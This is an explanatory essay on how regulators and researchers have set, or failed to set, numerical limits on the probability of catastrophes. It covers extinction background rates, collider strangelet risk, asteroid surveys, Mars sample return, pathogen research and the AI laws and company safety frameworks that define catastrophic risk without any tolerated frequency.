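For extinction, the best evidence is that it hasn't happened. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of the species to limit the combined risk from all natural hazards, including unknown ones. If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is

e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the annual chance is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving that long would be 10%. The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old, and the same 10% test gives an annual chance of 1 in 870,000.

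Only a species that has survived can make this calculation, so a long record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this by assuming that humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before anyone could study the record. If the step could happen at any time, a high extinction rate would mean that most species that reached it did so early. A 200,000-year record is therefore still informative, and the limits rise by less than a factor of two. The argument fails only if science necessarily takes nearly 200,000 years to emerge. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some human groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere.

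Other evidence is consistent with this. The highest estimates for mammals are about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median species lifespan among hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) is about 620,000 years. The fossil record shows about 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues that this record is weak evidence about the danger now. The people who survived past eruptions and impacts were few and scattered, and most lived by hunting and gathering, whereas eight billion people now depend on fertiliser, electricity and trade. A natural hazard that our ancestors survived could cause global civilisation to collapse, and most of human history can't test this because it predates civilisation. Baum thinks collapse might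 matter almost as much as extinction if the survivors never recovered. He also suggests dropping the distinction between natural and human-caused catastrophes.

The two positions are compatible on extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and that a natural disease could now spread further because of travel. They also point out that a larger population, a wider habitat and better technology have reduced some extinction risks. Baum's criticism is more damaging to anyone who uses the survival record to dismiss smaller catastrophes. Humanity would survive an event that killed a million people, or even a billion, so its survival sets no useful limit on how often such events happen.

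The record also sets no limit on the risk from dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear weapons or advanced AI. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, his lower figure would imply an extinction risk that year of more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural hazards together.

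### The rule of three

The survival formula also shows how long a clean record has to be before it demonstrates compliance with a limit. Suppose that an event has not happened in n years. The highest yearly rate that still gives a 5% chance of such a record satisfies e^(−μn) = 0.05, so

μ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. A century without an event shows only that the rate is probably below 3% a year.

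| Limit | Yearly frequency | Event-free years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Reclamation's floor | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| Hong Kong's cut-off | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |
| British line extended to 8 billion deaths | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 2.4 trillion |
| Dutch line extended to a million deaths | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3,000 trillion |

Three billion years is about two thirds of the age of the Earth, and 2.4 trillion years is more than 170 times the age of the universe.

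Baum uses a different formula, 1/(3n), which gives about 2 in a million a year for n = 200,000 years of survival. This is a best guess, not an upper bound. At that rate, a record as clean as ours would have a 72% chance of occurring. A regulator who wants assurance needs the upper bound from the same record, which is nine times higher.

Pooling similar sites helps, as it does with dams. If a thousand laboratories operate for 30 years without a catastrophic release, the resulting 30,000 laboratory-years put an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 a year on the rate for each laboratory. The upper limit for all thousand together is still 10% a year. Pooling also assumes that the laboratories are alike, but the one most likely to cause a disaster may be doing something new.

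Engineers therefore estimate very small probabilities by multiplying larger ones. If a release requires three barriers to fail at the same time, and each fails one time in 1,000, the calculated chance is 10⁻⁹. About 3,000 tests without a failure would support the figure for each barrier, but the multiplication also assumes that the barriers fail independently, which no practical number of tests would show. If a fire, a flood or a tired technician disables all three in one case out of 100,000, the true chance is 10,000 times the calculated one.

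Natural processes sometimes provide a long enough record to estimate the risk from a new technology. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years, and physicists have used its survival to put an upper limit on the estimated risk from particle colliders. Few other new technologies have a natural counterpart with such a long history.

### When the analysis may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg generalise the problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). An analysis that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the chance *if the analysis is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the analysis is sound, the total probability is

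P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an analysis puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻⁹, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the catastrophe happens if the analysis is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷, which makes the total probability about 100 times the published figure. Reducing the calculated probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would make practically no difference to the total.

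A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in a risk estimate is not pessimistic. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American physicists expected a yield of about 6 megatons because they had assumed that one lithium isotope in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. That assumption was wrong, and the yield was 15 megatons. A flaw can lie in the theory, in the model that applies it or in the arithmetic. Ord and his colleagues used retractions of scientific papers to estimate a rough error rate, although retractions miss the errors that nobody finds.

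A flawed analysis may also have overstated the risk, but this has little effect on the total. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ can be too high by at most 10⁻⁹, while it can be too low by a factor of a million. For the same reason, Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that greater uncertainty about a very small risk usually means a greater risk.

A more serious reply is that the formula doesn't supply the chance of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed. A mistake in a proof that a bridge is safe does not make the bridge likely to fall. Someone could use the formula to assign a new bread recipe a 1 in 10 million chance of causing extinction, on the grounds that any argument for its safety might contain an error. The second term is only as good as the reason for thinking that the activity could be dangerous at all.

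Experience can provide a rough value. People have tried a very large number of new things without destroying the world. If a million of them were similar to the proposed activity, the rule of three limits the average risk of each to about 3 in a million. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the second term is then at most 3 × 10⁻⁹. This limit is reassuring for bread but much less so for a pathogen designed to spread, because few past activities resemble it. For a natural hazard, the survival record can be used in the same way. Multiplying the limit of 1 in 870,000 a year by a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw gives about 10⁻⁹ a year.

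Independent analyses also reduce the chance of error. If two arguments for safety each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But experts in the same field tend to share theories, data and training, so their errors are often related. At Hong Kong's fuel depot, for example, the assessors and the officials who agreed with them relied on the same list of known causes. A second analysis helps most when it uses different evidence, such as a survival record alongside a physical model.

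## Limits proposed for colliders, asteroids, Mars samples and pathogen research

No regulator has extended an F-N limit line to global events, but a few people have had to decide what probability of catastrophe was acceptable, or have proposed a limit for others to use. Their cases show how such limits have worked in practice.

### Three in a million

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse and start a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes an interview with Compton that the writer Pearl Buck published in 1959. According to Buck's article, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of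 disaster was more than "approximately three in one million", and the calculated figure was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that limit was equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths.

There is no sign that anyone calculated such a probability. A 1946 report by three Manhattan Project scientists compared the energy that burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always larger. The result is a safety margin, which can't be converted into odds. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in 1976 that ignition was "simply impossible" and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In a 1991 interview reproduced in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015), Bethe said that Compton had never seen the calculations. Horgan's article gives the figure as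 one in three million, a ninth of Buck's.

The physicist Adrian Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because he could easily have corrected Buck's account and apparently never did. Bethe told Kent in 2000 that he guessed Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Buck also quotes Compton as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the chance of ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any odds. The figure is therefore poor evidence of what the project's leaders would have tolerated, although writers on AI still cite it.

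### The Moon as evidence

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In a letter to *Scientific American*, the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned a speculative danger that the collisions might create a "strangelet", a lump of matter rich in particles called strange quarks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called this implausible, but journalists wrote about it, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to report on it.

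The panel relied mainly on theory. Its revised report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), lists four unlikely conditions that must all hold for a disaster to happen. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) must last long enough to do harm, they must be negatively charged, and a hot collision must be able to make them. One model gave a chance of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ that the collider would ever make a typical dangerous strangelet.

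They also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei, have struck the Moon for about 5 billion years without turning it into strange matter. Let p be the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet, and M the number of comparable collisions on the Moon, after allowing for strangelets that would break up before stopping. The expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon is then Mp, and since the Moon is still there, Mp is probably not much above 1. The collider would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so

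P(catastrophe) < 2 × 10¹¹ / M

| Collisions on the Moon that count as comparable | M | Limit on the chance of catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energies | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, at lower energies | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at the collider's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, at the collider's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | None |

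There is no bound if the natural collisions must match the collider's as closely as possible. The panel gave the most weight to the first row, because theory suggests that lower energies are better for making strangelets and that iron is nearly as good as gold. But this choice relies on the theory that the evidence from the Moon was supposed to check.

The Moon's survival is also only weak evidence against a risk at the stated bound, because the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving if Mp were exactly 1. Under the 95% standard from the previous section, every bound in the table would be three times higher.

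The panel's original report gave a bound of about 10⁻⁴ for iron at the collider's energy and said that it left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the panel withdrew the phrase and refined its calculation, which lowered the bounds tenfold. The revised report doesn't state an acceptable limit. Kent's published paper mistakenly gave the worst bound as 1 in 5,000. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) recounts that he corrected it to 1 in 10,000 after the legal scholar Eric Johnson couldn't reproduce it.

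### Exploding stars

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found a possible flaw in the argument from the Moon. A cosmic ray hits the Moon at enormous speed, and any strangelet it made might continue at nearly the same speed and break up. But two beams that meet head-on could leave a strangelet almost at rest. The physicists therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into newly forming stars and make them explode like supernovae. Astronomers would have noticed if this had raised the number of supernovae by half, so p is at most 10⁻¹⁹. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the chance of catastrophe is at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years.

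Dar and colleagues concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Their bound doesn't show this, because a 1 in 500 million chance of destroying the Earth each year would add up to a 63% chance over that period.

The bound does not cover a strangelet that lasts longer than a ten-millionth of a second, which is enough to do harm on Earth, but decays long before it reaches a star. Jaffe and colleagues, who point out that this might happen, consider it highly contrived and think no limit is possible if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics. For ALICE, an experiment at CERN's then-planned Large Hadron Collider (LHC) with about 30 times the energy, Dar and colleagues found a safety margin 53,000 times smaller. This raises their yearly bound to roughly 1 in 10,000, and they advised further work.

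The same method works much better for another hypothetical disaster, in which a collision changes empty space into a more stable state. The change would spread at the speed of light, so every comparable natural collision whose effects could have reached us counts as evidence. There have been about 10⁴⁷ of them, which puts the collider's risk below 2 × 10⁻³⁶, low enough to satisfy any limit yet proposed.

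### 120 expected deaths

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, his reply to both groups, Kent sets the theoretical arguments aside and considers whether the bounds alone would be reassuring. If the true risk were as high as the bounds allow, the expected deaths in a population of 6 billion would be 120 under the supernova bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 60,000 under the Moon bound of 10⁻⁵. Keeping expected deaths below one requires a bound below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Only the most favourable Moon bound is that low, and it allows about an eighth of an expected death.

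These figures are ceilings. Kent stresses that the true risk may be zero, and that it is exactly zero if current theory is right.

De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, which gives 120 expected deaths for six billion people. A chance of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is trivial as an individual risk, about the same as an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. But Kent asks how many deaths people would accept if the collider were certain to cause exactly that number. He guesses fewer than ten or so, and is confident that the US government would not have authorised a machine certain to kill 120 people.

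Kent treats a tiny chance of losing 6 billion lives as equivalent to a certain loss of 120. This assumes that harm grows at least in proportion to the death toll, which he presents as a standard principle of risk analysis. The experiments on large accidents don't support this principle as a description of what people prefer. If harm instead grows as the death toll raised to the power 0.84, the exponent from the study of road accidents, the same gamble is only as bad as about four certain deaths. However, road accidents are a poor guide to extinction, and anyone who thinks that every death counts equally has to accept the figure of 120.

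### From a radiation rule to 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻²²

Kent then looked for an existing policy with which a limit on catastrophe should be consistent. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required the risk of serious harm from a nuclear waste site to stay below 10⁻⁵ a year, and wanted operators to keep reducing it until it was below 10⁻⁶. The rule protected the people most at risk, typically a group of between a few and a few hundred. Kent treats it as a refusal to accept a chance above 10⁻⁶ a year of killing about five people. That is 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year, and spreading the same number over everyone alive gives

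5 × 10⁻⁶ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

This is an extended line with a slope of −1, about 2,000 times stricter than the British societal line extended the same way. Kent says aversion to large disasters would lower the limit further.

The weakest step is the choice of anchor point. The board's figures are limits on individual risk, but Kent interprets 10⁻⁶ as a limit on a five-death accident. For a group of 300 people who could all die together, the same reasoning would give 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Starting from the firm limit of 10⁻⁵, instead of the level at which operators could stop looking for improvements, would raise either result tenfold. All these figures are still far below the lowest risk that the collider bounds could establish.

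The limit of 10⁻²² comes from counting future lives. Suppose that about 10¹⁰ people at a time live for 100 years each over the billion years that the Earth has left:

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷ lives

This is about 10⁷ times the number of people alive, so Kent divides the limit of 10⁻¹⁵ by 10⁷. He argues that future lives have equal value partly because the radiation board gave later generations at least as much protection as people now. But protecting people who will exist is different from counting it as a loss if they never exist. Kent admits it is unclear who bears that loss.

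Kent suggests testing readers' views with a question much like Parfit's, about whether extinction is far worse than near-extinction. He thinks policy should follow the majority's answer, which nobody knew when he wrote. The British survey by Schubert and his colleagues later found that most people, when not prompted, did not think extinction uniquely bad. By Kent's standard, the case for 10⁻²² is therefore much weaker than the case for 10⁻¹⁵.

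### Objections to Kent's limits

The most obvious objection Kent considers is that he counts the risk but ignores the benefits of the research. He replies that the comparison with 120 certain deaths already allows for the benefits, because people who value the research would still refuse to kill 120 people for it. But he concedes that 10⁻¹⁵ might be too strict, since the research has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives. This argument relies on the benefits justifying the risk, a case Brookhaven had not made, and anyone who uses it can't also call the risk negligible.

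Limits as low as 10⁻¹⁵ might also stop far more than colliders. Kent thinks this objection is defeatist until someone identifies the activities that would have to stop. He says more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on the collider's risk. That is plausible for one well-defined mechanism, but no amount of research is likely to show a risk as low as 10⁻¹⁵ for a laboratory or new technology whose dangers nobody can list. Kent accepts that a consistent policy would need reconsidering if it proved impossible.

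Others told Kent that preserving life isn't all that matters, since people happily take risks for pleasure, and that humanity might reasonably do the same. He agrees that this is arguable. He considers only deaths because preserving life is the most widely shared value, and he knows of no agreed alternative.

The most important objection in practice was a comparison with natural hazards. An asteroid 10 kilometres across strikes the Earth with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ a year. If the chance that such an impact causes extinction is between 10% and 100%, the natural risk of extinction is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is below about 10⁻⁹ a year, or much smaller than that in a stricter version. People involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed the test as a possible justification for the collider bounds.

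The supernova bound, at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, is slightly too high to meet even the looser version, and the Moon bound for iron at the collider's energy is 1,000 times too high. Kent also rejects the principle. Everyone now alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, but that would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unconsenting people a year. Asteroid impacts can also be prevented, as NASA has since shown by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid in 2022 and measurably changing its orbit.

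### What happened to the collider

The collider started in 2000 and ran until early 2026, far longer than the ten years that the panel had assumed. Johnson describes how Brookhaven also added copper and uranium and upgraded the machine to produce many times more collisions. The bounds rise in proportion to the number of collisions, so ten times as many would raise a bound of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. In 2014, Brookhaven physicists answered a question about safety by saying that the collisions so far had caused "no issue". That is limited reassurance, because a strangelet might take many years to grow inside the Earth.

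Nobody outside the project had the power to impose a limit. The US Department of Energy owns the laboratory and largely regulates its own research, and Johnson argues that courts have ways to avoid ruling on such risks. The judge Richard Posner noted that every member of the panel either planned to take part in the experiments or wanted their results. Kent recommended that society agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment take part in the debate.

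The LHC raised the same question a few years later. Ord and colleagues wrote the condition for running it as

6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X) ≤ l

where l is the acceptable number of expected deaths. They included the chance that the safety analysis was flawed, and could find no plausible values that met the condition without considerable further argument. The LHC went ahead as well.

### Plutonium over the Earth

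A dispute about the Cassini spacecraft, which NASA launched towards Saturn in 1997, was as much about how many people an accident would kill as how likely it was. Cassini carried plutonium for power and had to swing past the Earth in 1999 to gain speed. NASA put the chance that it would burn up in the atmosphere at less than one in a million, and estimated about 5,000 deaths if it did. Critics estimated 200,000, a million and 40 million deaths.

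If the whole risk is assigned to the year of the fly-by, the extended British line allows an annual chance of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for an accident that kills 5,000 people, so Cassini meets the limit on NASA's figures. For an accident that kills a million, the line allows only 10⁻⁸, and a one-in-a-million chance of such an accident would be 100 times over the limit.

The probability was doubtful too. According to Johnson, NASA put the chance of Cassini going off course through a software error at 3 in a trillion, and through an error in the navigation design at 7 in 10 billion. Cassini passed Earth safely. Weeks later, NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones.

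### Asteroids

In 2000 a British government task force under Harry Atkinson reported on the danger from asteroids and comets. It argued that regulators already had well-established criteria, such as HSE's, for very rare and very severe accidents, and that governments should judge impacts in the same way. Its main proposal was a new survey telescope in the southern hemisphere, which Britain did not build.

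Individual and societal risk limits give opposite answers for asteroids. Suppose an asteroid 1 kilometre across would kill a quarter of the world's population. At NASA's estimate of one such impact in 700,000 years, each person's chance of dying is about 1 in 2.8 million a year, which HSE would regard as very low. But expected deaths are nearly 2,900 a year, and the frequency is about 290,000 times what the extended British line allows for 2 billion deaths. A regulator would close a factory that exceeded the limit by this much, but has no such power over a natural hazard.

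American policy therefore set search goals. In 1998 NASA aimed to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre within ten years, and it reached that level around 2010. Astronomers can calculate a known asteroid's path for about a century ahead, and nearly all the large ones turn out to be no threat for that period. If the survey finds 90% of them and none is on course to hit, the estimated risk from large asteroids falls to about a tenth of its earlier level.

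In 2003 a NASA team used cost-benefit analysis to choose the next goal, removing 90% of the remaining risk from smaller objects. Congress wrote a version of this goal into law in 2005, requiring NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across by the end of 2020. NASA had found fewer than half by then, and is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to continue the search.

Neither goal sets a tolerable level of risk. On the assumptions above, expected deaths from undiscovered large asteroids were still in the hundreds a year after the first survey, tens of thousands of times above the extended line. The goals were useful because astronomers can estimate how many asteroids exist, count the ones they have found and report the difference to Congress.

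### Mars samples

Rocks from Mars might contain living organisms, and although most scientists think these are very unlikely to harm life on Earth, they can't rule it out. NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) therefore planned to keep the chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle above a certain size into the Earth's environment below one in a million. In 2012 the European Science Foundation, advising ESA, kept the probability but reduced the particle size from 0.2 micrometres to 0.01. The larger size had been chosen with small bacteria in mind, and the smaller one also covers viruses and the virus-like particles that carry genes between microbes.

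The one-in-a-million probability seems to be borrowed from other fields, since it doesn't depend on any estimate of what a Martian microbe might do. US agencies have long used the same number for a quite different risk, that of a single death. Johnson notes that this level of risk can be enough to trigger action by the Food and Drug Administration or the Environmental Protection Agency.

The criterion limits the chance of a release, which comes before any harm. The chance of catastrophe is the chance of a release multiplied by the chance that the released particle contains an organism that survives on Earth and spreads disastrously. If a biologist estimated the second factor at one in a million, a mission that just met the criterion would have a 10⁻¹² chance of causing a catastrophe. For an event that killed everyone, this is slightly below the extended British limit. But nobody can measure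 the second factor, and if it were 1 in 100, the chance of catastrophe would be 10⁻⁸.

Engineers can work with this criterion because it leaves out the biology. They can test seals, drop-test containers and calculate the chance that a capsule breaks open on landing. They still face the usual difficulty of showing that several barriers won't fail together, but a probability of 10⁻⁶ is much easier to support than one of 10⁻¹⁵.

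No spacecraft has yet had to meet the limit proposed for Mars samples. NASA's Perseverance rover has been collecting samples since 2021, but in January 2026 Congress declined to fund the existing programme to bring them back. China plans to launch its own sample-return mission, Tianwen-3, around 2028.

### Pathogen research

In 2011 two research teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared that a laboratory worker might become infected and start a pandemic. Some relevant accident records exist for this risk, unlike the risk of a collider producing a strangelet.

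In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby called for a moratorium on such work and estimated its risk. US laboratories handling dangerous pathogens at the second-highest level of containment had recorded four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. Models of flu outbreaks gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a widespread epidemic. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. Assuming a pandemic would kill between about 20 million and 1.6 billion people, Lipsitch and Inglesby put expected deaths at 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory-year.

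Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret teams in Rotterdam, replied that the general record did not apply to his laboratory, where vaccinated staff worked with many additional precautions. He calculated that it would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years, a frequency below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that 33 billion years is more than twice the age of the universe.

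The two critics' lowest estimate is over 3 million times Fouchier's. For a pandemic that kills 20 million people, the extended British line allows a frequency of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Fouchier's estimate for his laboratory is about one-seventeenth of that limit, while the critics' lowest estimate is 200,000 times the limit. The limit can't settle the argument when the estimates lie so far on either side of it.

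Lipsitch and Inglesby drew on only four infections, none of them with a modified flu virus, in laboratories that varied a great deal. Fouchier multiplied many protective factors together, which works only if they fail independently. His result is also so low that overlooking a single escape route with a probability of one in a million a year would make it wrong by a factor of more than 30,000. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is a more credible starting point because it rests on actual infections, but it may be much too high for the best laboratories.

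The US government stopped new funding for some of this research in October 2014 and commissioned a large risk-benefit study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The 2016 report found too little reliable data on human error in laboratories to support absolute estimates. It mostly compared the risks of working with modified pathogens and natural strains. These comparisons help officials see which experiments need the most care, but a result such as "ten times riskier than the natural virus" can't be placed on an F-N graph unless the risk of working with the natural virus is known.

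Officials never adopted a numerical limit. Under the framework that replaced the funding pause in December 2017, reviewers had to judge whether a project's potential benefits justified its risks, and a broader policy published in May 2024 kept that approach. In May 2025, the day before the new policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", work that could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. His order defines the research by its possible consequences but gives no probability or death toll. Officials had 120 days to replace the 2024 policy and missed that deadline in September 2025.

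### What made a number usable

| Case | Number | What it limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb | 3 in a million, as reported | Chance of destroying the Earth | No calculation produced a probability to compare with it |
| Collider, Kent | 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²² a year | Chance of killing everyone | Brookhaven did not adopt it |
| Collider, asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ a year | Chance of killing everyone | Officials discussed it informally |
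| Asteroid surveys | 90% found | Share of objects still undiscovered | NASA met the first goal and missed the second |
| Mars samples | 1 in a million | Chance of releasing a particle | Planners used it, but no mission has tested it |
| Pathogen research | None | Reviewers weigh risks and benefits | US funding paused under the 2025 order |

The limits that people have managed to use apply to steps before any deaths, where an engineer can improve a seal or an astronomer can count asteroids. Kent's limits apply to the catastrophe itself, where the only evidence is theory or a natural record that may not match the experiment. His limits are better justified, because he states how many deaths they permit and why. The Mars criterion and the asteroid goals are easier to check, but someone still has to estimate how many people a particle or an undiscovered asteroid might kill.

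Someone must also be able to enforce the limit. Congress could set a goal for NASA and ask for progress reports. The Brookhaven panel assessed its own laboratory's collider, and when Kent challenged the panel's standard, it withdrew the standard and the experiment continued. An agreed limit might not have stopped the collider, since the panel believed that theory alone ruled out a disaster, but the laboratory would have had to state that belief as a probability and defend it.

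Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh have proposed a way to connect limits on measurable quantities to limits on probability. Environmental scientists recommend boundaries that governments can monitor, such as 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, to avoid crossing dangerous thresholds. Baum (2014), in *Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk*, points out that staying within a boundary doesn't guarantee safety. He suggests that policymakers choose an acceptable probability of crossing the threshold and calculate the boundary from it, but he doesn't propose a value for that probability. For a laboratory, policymakers would choose a tolerable chance of a pandemic and calculate how many staff infections it allows. With Lipsitch and Inglesby's range of 5% to 60% for the chance that an infection spreads, a limit of 10⁻⁸ a year on pandemics would allow at most one infection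 every 5 million to 60 million laboratory-years.

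## Limits for AI catastrophes

California's main AI safety law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and HSE's 2001 criterion both single out events that harm 50 people, but only HSE attached a frequency to that number, 1 in 5,000 a year. SB 53 concerns "frontier models", the AI models trained with the most computing power. *California SB 53* (2025), as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

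On an F-N graph, this definition is a vertical line at 50 people. It sets no frequency above which such an event is intolerable.

### Death tolls without frequencies

Legislators have argued about the toll more than the probability. An earlier version of SB 53 set the toll at 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and so did New York's original RAISE Act bill, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to the New York law on 27 March 2026, with enforcement from 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The amended definition, quoted in the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, is almost identical to California's. Halving the toll would double the tolerated frequency under a limit line with a slope of −1, but these laws set no frequency, so halving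 it only widens their scope.

*The Great American AI Act*, a June 2026 federal discussion draft from the office of Representative Jay Obernolte, also covers a foreseeable and material risk to more than 50 people. Its definition of an audit mentions "acceptable levels" of catastrophic risk mitigation but does not specify any.

SB 53 requires each large developer to set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities in a published framework, and to comply with that framework. The state can fine a company that violates its framework, but it can enforce a probability limit only if the company has set one.

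The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a numerical method. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that signatories need criteria for accepting a risk and must add a safety margin for errors in their assessments. They may express a risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. The code's example of a numerical matrix pairs "X-Y%" with "X-Y EUR damage", so the company fills in both ranges.

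The developers' frameworks mostly set thresholds for the severity of harm. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table shows their findings on risk tolerance, with HSE's criterion for comparison. Some developers have since revised their frameworks.

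| Rule or framework | Harm | Tolerated frequency |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, 2001 | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | None |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | None |
| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
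| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread losses from automated fraud | None |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm" | None |

None of the 12 developers expressed its tolerance as a severity combined with a probability, or described how it had arrived at a tolerance, for example by consulting the public. Meta scored highest on defining a tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. These scores measure what companies wrote down. A company might have a private limit or take more care than its document promises, but outsiders can't check a private limit.

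As of late 2026, no government or major developer appears to have adopted a numerical limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe. In September, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) described the thresholds in use as largely qualitative or based on what a model can do.

### Proposals for a numerical limit

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, made an early case for a limit on AI risk. Under their template, an AI system must not raise the chance of a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They left both numbers blank. They found that regulators in other industries mostly copy each other, but copying gives no clear answer for AI. For events with 1,000 deaths, a British committee on the transport of dangerous substances set the limit at 10⁻⁴ a year, and the Swiss environment office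 set it at 10⁻⁹ for fixed installations and tunnels. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000 even without extending them to larger events.

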